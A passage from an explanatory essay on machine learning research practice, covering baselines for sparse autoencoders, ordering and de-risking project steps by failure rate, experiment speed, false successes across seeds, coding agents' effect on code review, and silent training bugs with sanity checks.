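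In the same exchange, a member of the DeepMind team answers that no single experiment changed his mind. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had other known faults, and the few successes seemed contrived. He would have been content if SAE probes had come close to linear ones. This matters because a linear probe at 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement, so the test could show that SAEs were worse but not that they were better. The team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority, but still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

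In a newer reply on steering, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report that SAEs can come close to LoRA on AxBench if researchers use labelled data to choose and describe the latents. If their scores are comparable with the earlier ones, SAEs would have risen from about 0.17 to roughly 0.6, which suggests that the original comparison used them poorly. They would still score well below prompting's 0.89, and needing labels makes them less appealing.

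The evidence clearly favours a linear probe for detecting a concept when you already have labelled examples of it. The evidence is much weaker on whether SAEs can help find things nobody thought to label.

### Methods that pay off only with scale

A researcher who always keeps whichever method performs best today may discard one that needs more data or computing power. Neural networks were not the leading method for recognizing objects in photographs until 2012, when a large one won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Schulman points out that it had no radically new components and got its result by combining many small improvements. Several of those might have failed his own test for small gains if judged one at a time. *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, observes more generally that methods able to exploit more computation have repeatedly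 overtaken methods built on human knowledge of a task.

Baselines are still useful, but this means comparing methods at several training set sizes. Suppose the neural network for complaints gets 72% with 500 training messages, 77% with 2,000 and 82% with 8,000, while the two-word search stays at 80% throughout. A team that stopped at 500 messages would drop the network, while one that tested all three sizes would see it gain five points with each fourfold increase in data and might pay for more labels. It shouldn't count on 87% at 32,000 messages, though, since such gains usually shrink.

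AxBench allows a rough comparison across model sizes, because Wu and colleagues tested models with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Averaged over the two layers tested in each model, the steering score for prompting rose from 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger. The steering score for SAEs stayed at about 0.16 or 0.17, and their detection score, with latents chosen by description, fell from 0.75 to 0.65. On these figures, prompting gains from scale and SAEs do not, so Sutton's argument seems to support the baseline.

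Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the SAEs themselves can also be made larger. Kantamneni and colleagues found that going from about 16,000 latents to a million made relatively little difference to their probes. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was small compared with the variation between individual SAEs and was not statistically significant. These results may not be final, because, as Steinhardt writes, a researcher whose attempt fails may have tried only 0.1% of the possible ways to implement the idea.

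## Which part of a project should come first?

A baseline and a ceiling can show that a project has room to succeed, but the researcher still has to choose which part to work on first. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt argues against the most tempting choice for projects whose parts must all succeed, such as a proof that depends on several intermediate results.

He used to start with the easiest part. This was a good way to warm up, but he often finished the easy parts and then hit an obstacle in the hard one that ruined the whole plan. For example, he might spend a while making sure that an algorithm's estimates would approach the right answer as the data grew, then realize that the algorithm wasn't flexible enough for realistic uses. He couldn't just replace the hard part, so he had to rethink the project, and most of the earlier work was wasted.

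Starting with the hardest part isn't always better, because "hard" can mean either likely to fail or time-consuming. Suppose a project needs both of these tasks to succeed. One is a tricky calculation of a familiar kind, which takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success. The other is new to the researcher and has a 65% chance, but takes two hours. If the researcher starts with the calculation and stops if it fails, the expected time is 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8 hours. In the other order, it is 2 + 0.65 × 12 = 9.8 hours.

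Steinhardt therefore orders tasks by how much information they provide per unit of time, where information means the chance of finding out that the project won't work. If two tasks take equally long, it is better to start with one that has a 5% chance of success than one that has a 50% chance. This differs from information theory, in which a task with a 50% chance is the most informative because its result is the hardest to predict.

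### When failure shows only at the end of a step

Suppose two steps take times *T*₁ and *T*₂ and succeed independently with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The researcher learns whether a step has failed only after finishing it, and goes on to the other step only if the first one worked. The expected time is

*T*₁ + *p*₁*T*₂ with step 1 first, and *T*₂ + *p*₂*T*₁ with step 2 first.

Step 1 should come first if its total is smaller, which means that (1 − *p*₂)*T*₁ < (1 − *p*₁)*T*₂. Dividing both sides by *T*₁*T*₂ gives

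(1 − *p*₁)/*T*₁ > (1 − *p*₂)/*T*₂.

So the researcher should start with the step that has the larger chance of failure per unit of time.

Sorting the steps by (1 − *p*)/*T*, largest first, gives the shortest expected time. This avoids having to compare every possible order, which is why Steinhardt thinks comparing expected times soon becomes impractical (ten steps can go in 3,628,800 orders). Swapping two neighbouring steps makes no difference to the steps before them, or to the steps after them, which the researcher reaches only if both have succeeded. The two-step comparison therefore settles which of the two should come first. Any unsorted plan has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair shortens the expected time. Repeating this eventually sorts the whole plan.

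This result is much older than Steinhardt's essay. In *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues trace it to three researchers who established it independently between 1960 and 1969. They also prove that doing steps in parallel never lowers the expected cost, so a deadline is the only reason to do it. This conclusion may not suit a researcher whose experiments run unattended overnight and who cares more about finishing soon than about using less machine time.

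The company from the last section, which wants to catch complaints in foreign-language voicemails, might make these guesses:

| Step | Time | Chance of success | (1 − *p*)/*T* per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get permission to use the recordings | 1 day | 80% | 0.2 |
| Transcribe them well enough | 5 days | 70% | 0.06 |
| Translate them well enough | 20 days | 50% | 0.025 |
| Build a screen for staff | 4 days | 99% | 0.0025 |

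In this order, the expected time is 17.3 days. It is 20.0 days if the company works from the step most likely to succeed to the least likely, and 24.0 days in the reverse order, hardest first. Hardest-first takes longest here because the company spends 20 days on translation before making a one-day request that has a one in five chance of ending the project.

Steinhardt estimates that sorting tasks by failure rate should make a researcher two to three times as efficient. The gain in this example is much smaller, but it can be larger when a project combines a quick, risky step with a long, safe one. If a one-day step has a 20% chance of success and a 20-day step has a 95% chance, the expected time is 5 days when the one-day step comes first and about 21 days when the 20-day step does.

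The rule is different for alternatives, where one success is enough. The researcher tries the second option only if the first fails, so the expected time is *T*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*T*₂. Ünlüyurt's (2025) review, *Sequential testing problem*, explains that the best order starts with the option with the largest *p*/*T*. Suppose an off-the-shelf translator takes two days to test and has a 30% chance of being good enough, while training a new one takes 20 days and has a 60% chance. Testing the existing translator first takes 16 days on average, compared with 20.8 days for the other order.

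### When failure can come at any moment

Researchers often discover that a step is doomed while they are still working on it. Steinhardt's second method assumes that failure is equally likely in every minute of a step, however long the step has already lasted. If λ is the failure rate, the chance of getting through a step of length *T* is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this equal to *p* gives

λ = −ln(*p*)/*T*.

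The steps should then go in order of λ, largest first. The comparison is the same as before, but it uses the average time spent on a step instead of its full length, because a step stops early if it fails. That average is (1 − *p*)/λ, so dividing the chance of failure, 1 − *p*, by it gives λ.

The two methods can put different tasks first. In Steinhardt's example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard task takes four hours and has a 40% chance.

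| When failure shows | Easy task, rate per minute | Hard task, rate per minute | Expected time, easy first | Expected time, hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 0.0033 | 0.0025 | 246 minutes | 252 minutes |
| At any moment | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | 169.9 minutes | 168.5 minutes |

If a task can fail at any moment, the hard task takes 157 minutes on average instead of 240, because it often fails early. The easy task rarely fails, so its average falls only from 30 minutes to 28. This change makes it better to start with the hard task, but the order makes little difference under either assumption.

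Steinhardt expects both assumptions to be somewhat wrong in practice. The first is more accurate for a training run that produces a meaningful score only when it finishes, and the second for implementing a new method, where the researcher could run into an obstacle on any day.

### De-risking

Researchers who only sort the steps finish each one before learning whether it works. Steinhardt expects a much larger gain from de-risking, which means finding out with little effort whether a part of a project can work before building it. He advises de-risking every part, as far as possible, before completing any.

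Steinhardt's example is a project that needs a dataset and a model trained on it. Preparing the dataset may mean finding enough disk space, converting the files and adding information from other sources. This is probably slower than training the model, but it seems to have to come first. He suggests downloading only a few thousand examples, reading some by hand and computing summary statistics. If the data are unsuitable, the researcher can look for another dataset, or conclude after several attempts that no suitable one exists, before training any models.

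De-risking can save time even though it adds work. Suppose the company runs a two-day pilot of the translation step, which would reveal 80% of the failures and never reject an approach that would have worked. The pilot has a 40% chance of ending the project, so it saves an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 days of translation work and takes two days to run. If the company runs it straight after getting permission, the expected time for the project falls from 17.3 days to 12.8. The chance of success is still 28%, and a successful project now takes 32 days instead of 30. Real pilots can also reject good ideas, and the more often they do, the less useful they are.

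If the fast version of an algorithm is difficult to write, Steinhardt suggests starting with a slow, simple one. For example, someone who wants to remove near-duplicates from 10,000 messages could compare every pair, which takes about 50 million comparisons. This would show, before anyone builds a faster search, whether removing near-duplicates changes the results. The slow version can later help debug the fast one, because both should give the same output. Starting with the slow version is less useful if the main uncertainty is whether a fast one is possible.

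In mathematics, a counterexample can serve the same purpose. If a proof depends on an intermediate claim, a counterexample to that claim rules out the proof, even if the final result is true. A counterexample to a related statement can also help. Suppose someone wants to prove that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, including both ends, never grows without limit. If their argument doesn't use the end points, it would also apply to the interval without them. But 1/*x* is continuous on that interval and grows without limit as *x* approaches 0, so the argument must be wrong. Steinhardt also recommends running simulations to check whether a statement seems true before trying to prove it.

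Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) applies de-risking to training language models. When the company trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens, its rule was never to change an established design without first testing that the change helped. The team tested one promising change at a time, kept it if it worked and compared the next one with the improved version. These changes are optional, so the project can go on without any that fail. Even so, some changes that looked promising in small experiments didn't help at full scale, and the team had to restart a training run after a trillion tokens.

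### Guesses, shared causes and changing goals

The probabilities in all these calculations are guesses. Steinhardt made up the ones in his examples, and he only sorts his real tasks into rough probability bands. His time estimates are more accurate. They are off by about 30% on average, though some are off by much more. He suggests dividing work into pieces of 20 minutes to two hours and recording how long each takes, and he expects people's estimates to improve within a few weeks.

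Rough guesses are often good enough, because a researcher is most likely to get the order of two steps wrong when their values of (1 − *p*)/*T* are close, and then the mistake adds little time. If failure shows only at the end of a step, the wrong order adds *T*₁*T*₂ times the difference between those values to the expected time. Guesses about safe steps need more care. Raising the easy task's chance of success from 90% to 95% halves its chance of failure and means the hard task should come first, while raising the hard task's chance of success from 40% to 45% lowers its chance of failure by only 8%.

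One way to allow for uncertainty is to give each step's probability of success a range. Tan and Nagarajan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing*, look for the order with the lowest expected cost in the worst case. When every step must succeed, a higher chance of success at one step means more expected time on the later ones. The worst case therefore has every probability at the top of its range, and a cautious planner would sort the steps using the most optimistic guesses. The project is also most likely to succeed in that case, so planning for it is an odd sort of caution for a researcher.

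The swap argument also requires that the steps be independent and can go in any order. Ünlüyurt explains that without those conditions, finding the best order is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large problem. For dependent steps, a fast method can find an order whose expected cost is at most four times the minimum. Most research plans are small enough that a computer can easily compare every order, since five steps have only 120. Knowing how the steps depend on each other is usually harder.

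Steps often depend on each other because they share a cause of failure. If most of the company's recordings are too noisy, transcription and translation will both fail. Someone can check for this in an hour or two by listening to 50 voicemails before starting either step.

A list of alternatives is also riskier than it looks if they could all fail for the same reason. If five approaches each have an independent 30% chance of working, there is an 83% chance that at least one will work. If they would all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30%. Steinhardt once spent months on approaches that were all failing for one reason, although he'd had the data to notice this within a couple of weeks. He now asks why each attempt failed, and he tries early on to show that an idea can't work, without treating discouragement as proof. If he feels pessimistic about an idea but can't show that it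 won't work, he often becomes more optimistic about it.

Ruling out a whole approach saves more time than ruling out one version of it. If a project has three steps and ten ways to do each, there are 1,000 combinations. A researcher who can test each step separately needs only 30 tests, but Steinhardt finds that the steps usually affect each other.

The goal may also change during the work. Steinhardt says the question is often how interesting a problem one can solve in some area, rather than whether one particular problem is solvable. He doesn't think this alters his principles much, but it weakens the calculation, which assumes that one failure makes all the other work worthless. If translation fails, the company may still want the transcripts for its other voicemails, which is a reason to do transcription earlier. A script that speeds up every later experiment may also be worth writing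 early, even if it carries almost no risk, though waiting gives the researcher a better idea of what it should do.

*Managing risks in research* (Reid, 2021) treats a change of goal as a risk. Reid draws on more than 15 years in industrial research, and his advice is mainly for projects that involve several people over several years. He listed about 50 risks for his own project, including that the team is solving the wrong problem or that someone has already solved it. He ranks risks as high, medium or low, picks the largest and tries to show that it will make the project fail. If full automation starts to look doubtful, for example, he might allow some human help and then ask whether users could do their share of the work. He revises the list every few months.

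Reid advises tackling the biggest risk first, but spends at most a week on a risk before reassessing it. If every investigation takes about a week, the risk most likely to end the project also has the highest chance of ending it per unit of time. Reid's method then largely agrees with Steinhardt's, even though it sounds like the hardest-first rule that Steinhardt rejects.

### A limited budget of risk

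Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, suggests deciding how much risk a project can bear and saving most of it for the important bets. Someone doing incremental work might accept only a 10% chance of failure, while someone with a very ambitious idea might accept 90%. A project can fail because the idea is wrong, but also because the code is too hard to write or runs too slowly, or because nobody fixes a solvable problem.

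The logarithm from the failure-rate formula makes this budget easy to calculate. The success probabilities of independent steps multiply, so their values of −ln(*p*) add up. If a team can accept a 90% chance of failure, its budget is −ln(0.1), or 2.30. Four engineering steps that each have an 80% chance of success use a total of 0.89, so the central idea needs at least a 24% chance of working. If a better engineer raises each step to 98%, the four steps use only 0.08, and the idea needs only an 11% chance.

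Gao therefore sees engineering skill as a way to take on more ambitious research. An engineer with a good track record can plan to "just scale it up" and expect to solve whatever problems arise. Trusted colleagues also reduce risk, but Gao warns that their reliability can be hard to judge without knowing their field. Good judgment about ideas matters too, because someone whose chosen directions work 10% of the time needs ten attempts per success on average, while someone at 0.1% needs a thousand.

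Gross and Bergstrom (2024) use an economic model of contracts to study why scientists avoid risky projects even when funders say they want them. In their model, nobody else can observe how hard a scientist worked or how risky the project was, so a risky project that fails can look like one the scientist neglected.

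## How fast should experiments be, and when should one give up?

The length of a project also depends on how long each experiment takes. Nanda tries to keep the feedback loop, from having an idea for an experiment to seeing its result, as short as possible. Researchers usually start a project confused, and each result changes what they want to try next, so they can't run all their experiments at once. Suppose a project needs 30 experiments, each planned after reading the last result. With overnight runs, it takes 30 working days. If a run takes an hour, and reading the result and setting up the next run takes another, the researcher can do four a day and finish in about eight days. Extra machines wouldn't shorten either schedule, though they help with experiments that don't depend on each other, such as repeating a run with several seeds.

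Running an experiment for longer than Perez's limit of 16 hours can delay the next one by a whole day. A 26-hour run started at six in the evening finishes at eight the next evening, so the researcher reads the result the morning after that and does half as many experiments a week.

Perez suggests shortening runs by using a smaller model, a shorter prompt or fewer test examples, perhaps 1,000 or even 300. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points with 300 examples and 0.95 with 1,000. A 300-example test is therefore precise enough to detect a ten-point drop in accuracy from a new prompt, but not a one-point gain.

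### From a single prompt to a training run

Perez tries to get a language model to do something in a fixed order, and skips a step only for a very strong reason:

1. Send the model 10 to 100 messages in a chat window, and rewrite the instructions after seeing its mistakes.
2. Add one to ten good examples to the prompt by hand.
3. Find a source of labelled examples and put as many as possible into the prompt.
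4. Sample several answers to each question and let another model pick the best (best-of-N sampling).
5. Fine-tune the model on labelled examples.
6. Train it with reinforcement learning, which uses a score for each answer instead of a correct answer to copy.

He treats the sixth step as a last resort because it takes longer and needs more complicated code. The fourth step often works as well as the sixth. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent, at least one of eight answers will be correct 94% of the time. This is an upper limit on accuracy, because it assumes that the other model always picks a correct answer when there is one. Reading the highest-scoring answers can also reveal a faulty scoring rule before anyone spends days training on it.

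Interpretability researchers need other shortcuts, because they usually want to understand a model rather than get it to do a task. Nanda writes code in a notebook, where he can run a few lines at a time, and keeps his results in a form he can plot however he likes. He tests code on the smallest available model and trains on a little data first to look for early signs that the idea works.

Chan, who also works on AI safety, gives new researchers similar advice in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*. Touching reality means getting concrete feedback on an idea, usually from an experiment. Writing code doesn't count until the researcher has used it to test something. Chan once spent several months on a project that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which are supposed to estimate their own uncertainty. Papers by impressive-seeming professors had reported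 good results with them. A few months after the project failed, a colleague found that many of these methods, including the one Chan had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions. Chan thinks trying some toy problems first would have saved him a lot of effort.

He also recommends reproducing each unfamiliar algorithm separately before combining them, because misunderstandings accumulate.

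Bernstein's slides for a Stanford course, *Velocity in Research*, distinguish velocity from progress. A student who tries many ideas in a week, all of which fail, has made little progress but has moved fast and learned a lot. To increase velocity, he suggests picking one question for the week and dividing the work into a core, which the answer depends on, and a periphery, which the student can fake or leave out.

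Liu and Gillespie, in a later version of *Velocity in Research*, give the example of a project that adds video to AudioCLIP, a model that relates images, text and sound. The plan is to download videos, take two frames from each, change the model to accept them and retrain it. Two weeks later, the team is still downloading. Liu and Gillespie would change the model first, using blank frames, then try two frames from a single video and download the rest last. But blank frames only show whether the code runs, so the team would still need to train the model on at least a small set of real videos to find out whether video improves it.

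### False successes

The more ideas a researcher tests, the more often a worthless one will look good by luck. At the 5% significance level, a change with no effect has a 5% chance of passing. If someone tests 20 such changes independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The problem remains even if some of the ideas are good. Suppose two of the 20 changes help, and the test has a 50% chance of detecting each. On average, one good change passes, along with 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 worthless ones, so nearly half of the apparent successes are false.

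The simplest remedy is to test every success again with new seeds and new test examples. A worthless change has only a 0.25% chance of passing both tests, so the chance of any false success among 20 worthless changes falls to about 5%. Another remedy is a statistical correction. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which compares ways of splitting text into tokens, uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method. This sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

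*p*₍*k*₎ ≤ 0.05 × *k*/*m*.

The first *k* results then count as successes. With 20 tests, the limits for the first four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05, the first three pass. The method aims to keep the expected share of successes that are false below 5%, which is less strict than trying to avoid even one false success.

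These calculations only work if the researcher knows how much scores vary by chance, and a few seeds can give a poor estimate of that. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms.

The same problem affects language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project in which researchers had been comparing single fine-tuning runs on a 1,000-question benchmark. The usual margin of error, which accounts for variation from the choice of questions, was ±3.4 points. When the researchers repeated the same training with different seeds, the scores varied by roughly twice that. They concluded that they had been reporting differences "finer than our ruler could resolve".

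*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, found little variation between seeds, but it did not retrain the model between runs. Across three runs of one model with different seeds, the standard deviation was below 0.5 points on every task measured. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the seed had little to change. In the paper, the main source of uncertainty is the choice of test items. Test items are also the main concern when comparing two finished models, but comparing two training methods requires repeating the training as well.

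Scores on small test sets vary even when the model stays the same. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), repeated evaluations of the same models on 30 competition maths problems had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points, even though each score averaged 32 attempts per problem. The paper treats differences of a point or less as noise. Somewhat larger differences may also be noise, because the difference between two scores varies more than either score does.

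The tokenizer study uses a stricter threshold for its main comparisons, about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. If a single run has a standard deviation σ and each method gets *n* seeds, the threshold is

2σ√(2/*n*).

The three accuracies given earlier for the complaint classifier, 89.8%, 90.3% and 91.1%, have a standard deviation of 0.66 points. A new version would need to lead by 1.9 points with one seed per method, 1.1 with three or 0.6 with ten. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the tokenizer study combines repeated runs from five tokenizers.

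Retraining a large language model several times usually costs too much. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies between the last few saved versions of the model in a single run. This is much cheaper, but all those versions share a seed, so the method could miss the effect of a seed that raises or lowers scores throughout the run.

Experiments on small models save time, but their results can mislead, as they did when Hugging Face tested changes for SmolLM3. Running more seeds at the small size wouldn't have solved this, because a change can reliably help a small model and still do nothing for a large one. It is safer to test a change at two or more sizes before relying on it.

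### Failing fast and giving up too soon

Nanda advises failing fast because people can lose weeks or months to a doomed direction. Schulman thinks researchers more often make the opposite mistake of switching problems too frequently. When they struggle with one idea, another looks more attractive, but its first results are usually disappointing too. Bernstein warns about people who hit an obstacle, decide after a week that the project has a fatal flaw and start another. He expects the next project to get stuck as well.

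How much should a failed pilot count against an idea? Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being sound. A pilot shows signs of life 40% of the time if the idea is sound, and 5% of the time if it isn't. After one failure, the chance that the idea is sound is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.21.

Each further failure multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, provided the pilots are independent:

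| Failed pilots | Chance that the idea is sound | Chance that the idea is sound and the next pilot shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 15% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 6% | 2.6% |

A success is much stronger evidence here than a failure, since one success raises the chance that the idea is sound from 30% to 77%. With a better pilot, one that detected sound ideas 80% of the time, a single failure would lower the chance to 8%, which is further than three failures of the weaker pilot would. If all three weak pilots used the same bad learning rate, the second and third might add no information. It is better to change any detail that could be hiding a good result before trying again.

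When to quit also depends on how long it takes to start something else. Suppose each pilot takes a day, and the researcher has plenty of other ideas that also have a 30% chance of being sound. If a new idea takes no time to set up, it is best to drop each one after a single failed pilot. The researcher then finds about 12 sound ideas per 100 days, compared with 8 when allowing up to four pilots per idea. If each new idea takes four days to set up, allowing up to four pilots is best, and the researcher finds 3.6 sound ideas per 100 days, compared with 2.4 when quitting after one failure. These figures ignore the time lost to following up unsound ideas whose pilots looked promising.

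So it makes sense to be quick to drop a prompt and slower to drop a project that took a month to prepare. This may explain part of the disagreement, since Nanda works in a field with unusually quick experiments, while Schulman was writing about problems that need long, concentrated effort.

Schulman suggests that researchers check whether they switch projects too often by looking back over several months of work. He expects many small dead ends, but thinks most of the time should have gone to projects that produced something, such as a paper or blog post. If much of it went to half-finished projects that hadn't clearly failed, he advises working on following through. He also suggests reserving a fixed amount of time, perhaps one day a week, for ideas unrelated to the main project, though he hadn't tried this himself.

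Nanda warns that different people need to hear different advice. Some stay too long with a failing idea and should learn to move on, while others never start because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity. Chan likewise describes two opposite mistakes, avoiding experiments and trusting results without asking why they happen. In December 2024, he thought his post had held up but no longer actively recommended it, partly because AI safety researchers had already moved towards experiments.

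### When speed should give way to care

Nanda divides the work after choosing a problem into three stages. In exploration, the researcher aims to gain information and should keep asking whether they are learning enough per unit of time. In understanding, they test particular hypotheses. In distillation, they reduce the findings to a few claims and gather enough evidence to persuade a sceptical reader.

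Exploration should be fast and can be untidy. A researcher may study a single odd prompt, or believe something false for a few days as long as they keep trying to disprove it. Testing 20 changes with one seed each is reasonable if the aim is to find two or three worth testing properly.

Researchers should slow down once they can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would count for or against it. They then need strong baselines, random samples instead of memorable cases, and enough seeds to tell an effect from noise. A slow but conclusive experiment may now be worth running, even if it would have been wasteful during exploration. Writing up the results, or distillation, requires stronger evidence still, because readers haven't seen everything that convinced the researcher.

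Nanda finds that junior researchers often get stuck because they think they have reached the testing stage when they are still exploring. They feel bad about having no clear hypothesis or next step, although this is normal during exploration. Researchers may also return to exploring after a strange result in testing.

### What coding agents have changed

In 2024, Perez gave implementation speed a 45% weight among the qualities he looked for in a collaborator, more than any other skill. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little help, have since made implementation much faster. If writing the code took 60% of the time for each experiment, and choosing the experiment and reading the result took 40%, writing the code five times as fast would make the whole process only 1.9 times as fast. Choosing experiments and reading results would then take 77% of the time.

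The best evidence on where the work goes next comes from commercial software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

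The developers chose when and how much to use the tools, so AI may not account for the whole increase. He and his colleagues estimate in their main analysis that AI use made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure, but some of their other methods give smaller effects.

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

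| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgment become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. They found no sudden fall in quality, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure would miss many defects.

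Other studies give less consistent results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than human ones, possibly because some agents got easier tasks, but that those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. It also cites a study in which many pull requests from agents got no review, which may partly explain the fast merging.

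None of this measures research directly. Review may matter even more in research, since broken experiment code often still produces a plausible result. Agents also make it easy to test many more variants. A researcher who tests 100 worthless variants at the 5% significance level should expect five false successes, and has a 99.4% chance of at least one.

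## When is a surprising result a bug?

Rerunning an experiment with new seeds can expose a lucky result, but a bug can produce the same misleading result every time. Ordinary software often crashes when something is wrong, while training code usually keeps running, because training reduces whatever loss the code computes on whatever data it supplies, even if the researcher intended something else. An error that produces a wrong result but no error message is called a silent bug.

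One of Karpathy's examples in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* is a developer who adds mirror images of the training pictures but forgets to swap the labels to match. The network can still work quite well, because it can learn to recognize mirror images and reverse its answers for them.

In another, the developer means to limit the size of each adjustment to the network but limits the loss instead. Suppose the complaint classifier's loss is capped at 2 for each message. The cap applies whenever the network gives the correct label a probability below e^(−2), or about 14%. A small change to the network then doesn't change the loss on that message, so the network learns nothing from the messages it gets most badly wrong. The classifier might still reach 85%, and the team might blame the idea.

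Other bugs raise the score. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If the code is off by one position, the input includes the token the model is supposed to predict, and the model can do very well by copying it.

### How hard silent bugs are to catch

In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent errors from software issue trackers, forums and industry reports. About a third came from the user's own code and another third from the framework, the software library that runs the training. The rest came mostly from mathematical routines, hardware and compilers. The study included only well-documented errors with a known cause, so it can't show how common silent errors are.

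One of the errors affected BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion parameters that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 graphics processors. The developers split most layers across several processors but gave each processor a full copy of some small layers. These copies were supposed to stay identical, but they drifted apart because a bug made the software limit the size of their updates on only one processor. The loss looked normal, and ten days passed before the developers found the problem while investigating a different error.

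Jiang and colleagues also reproduced 20 silent errors and tested whether ordinary monitoring would catch them. They set alarms for sudden jumps, missing progress and unusual values in measures such as loss and accuracy. The alarms caught two errors, and in both cases the network had stopped learning altogether. Their tool, TrainCheck, caught 18, all within one training step. It infers rules from programs that work, such as that copies of a layer must match, and checks them throughout training. With five or six programs to learn from, its false alarm rate stayed below 2%. It targets incorrect code, though, not poor choices such as a bad learning rate.

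*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep learning frameworks, where 24.3% of the bugs gave wrong results without a crash. The true share may be higher, since developers can't fix bugs they haven't noticed.

### The odds that a large gain is real

Large gains deserve suspicion even though most silent bugs make a network somewhat worse, because real large gains are rare and a few kinds of bug produce false ones easily. Suppose that 2% of projects have found a real large gain, which shows up in an experiment 80% of the time. Another 5% have a bug that can inflate the score, and it produces an equally large gain 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 projects, 16 of the 20 with a real gain would show it, and 15 of the 50 with a bug would show a false one. The chance that an observed gain is real is therefore 16/31, or about 52%.

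Now suppose the researcher runs a check that real effects pass 95% of the time and bugs pass 20%. On average, 15.2 of the 16 real gains and 3 of the 15 false ones pass, so a gain that passes is real with probability 15.2/18.2, or about 84%. If the gain fails, the probability drops to about 6%.

The same calculation is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after passing = odds before × (0.95 / 0.20).

A check is useful only if real effects pass it more often than bugs do. Training for longer is a poor check for leaked labels, because the gain would probably persist either way. Passing a second check as good as the first would raise the probability that the result is real to about 96%, but only if the second check were equally good at catching the bugs that the first one missed. Two checks that rely on the same faulty scoring code may both miss the fault.

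These figures leave out luck. If 1% of the other 930 projects also showed a large gain by chance, the initial probability would be about 40% instead of 52%. The prior matters even more. If 30% of projects found a real small gain, and bugs produced small gains as often as large ones, then before any check for bugs, an observed small gain would have about a 94% chance of being real.

### What each check rules out

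Karpathy recommends checking the loss at initialization, overfitting one batch and training with all inputs set to zero. Researchers also shuffle labels, repeat runs with new seeds and ask someone else to reimplement the code.

| Check | Expected result | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before training | 2.30 for ten balanced classes | Bad starting values, a wrongly computed loss | Wrong labels |
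| Training on one tiny batch | Loss close to zero | A network that isn't updating properly | Leakage, wrong labels |
| Shuffled labels | No better than always giving the commonest label | Labels that leak into the inputs | Test examples copied into the training data |
| Blank inputs | Worse than with real inputs | Inputs that never reach the network | Leakage through the inputs |
| New seeds | A similar gain | Luck in one training run | Any bug that all the runs share |
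| Independent reimplementation | A similar gain | Mistakes in the original code | Faulty data or tests that both versions use |

An untrained network should give each of ten classes a probability of about 10%, so its loss should be −ln(1/10), or 2.30. A loss of 5 would mean the network starts out giving high probability to wrong classes. A loss of 0.23 might mean the code divides by the number of classes when it shouldn't. This check can't detect wrong labels, because a network that gives every class 10% has the same loss whatever the labels are.

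When some classes are more common than others, Karpathy sets the network's starting output to match the class frequencies. The complaint classifier would start with a 30% probability of a complaint, giving an expected initial loss of −0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.7, or about 0.61, compared with 0.69 if it started at 50%.

To overfit one batch, the researcher trains the network on as few as two examples until it has memorized them. If the loss doesn't reach zero, Karpathy concludes that there is a bug and finds it before continuing.

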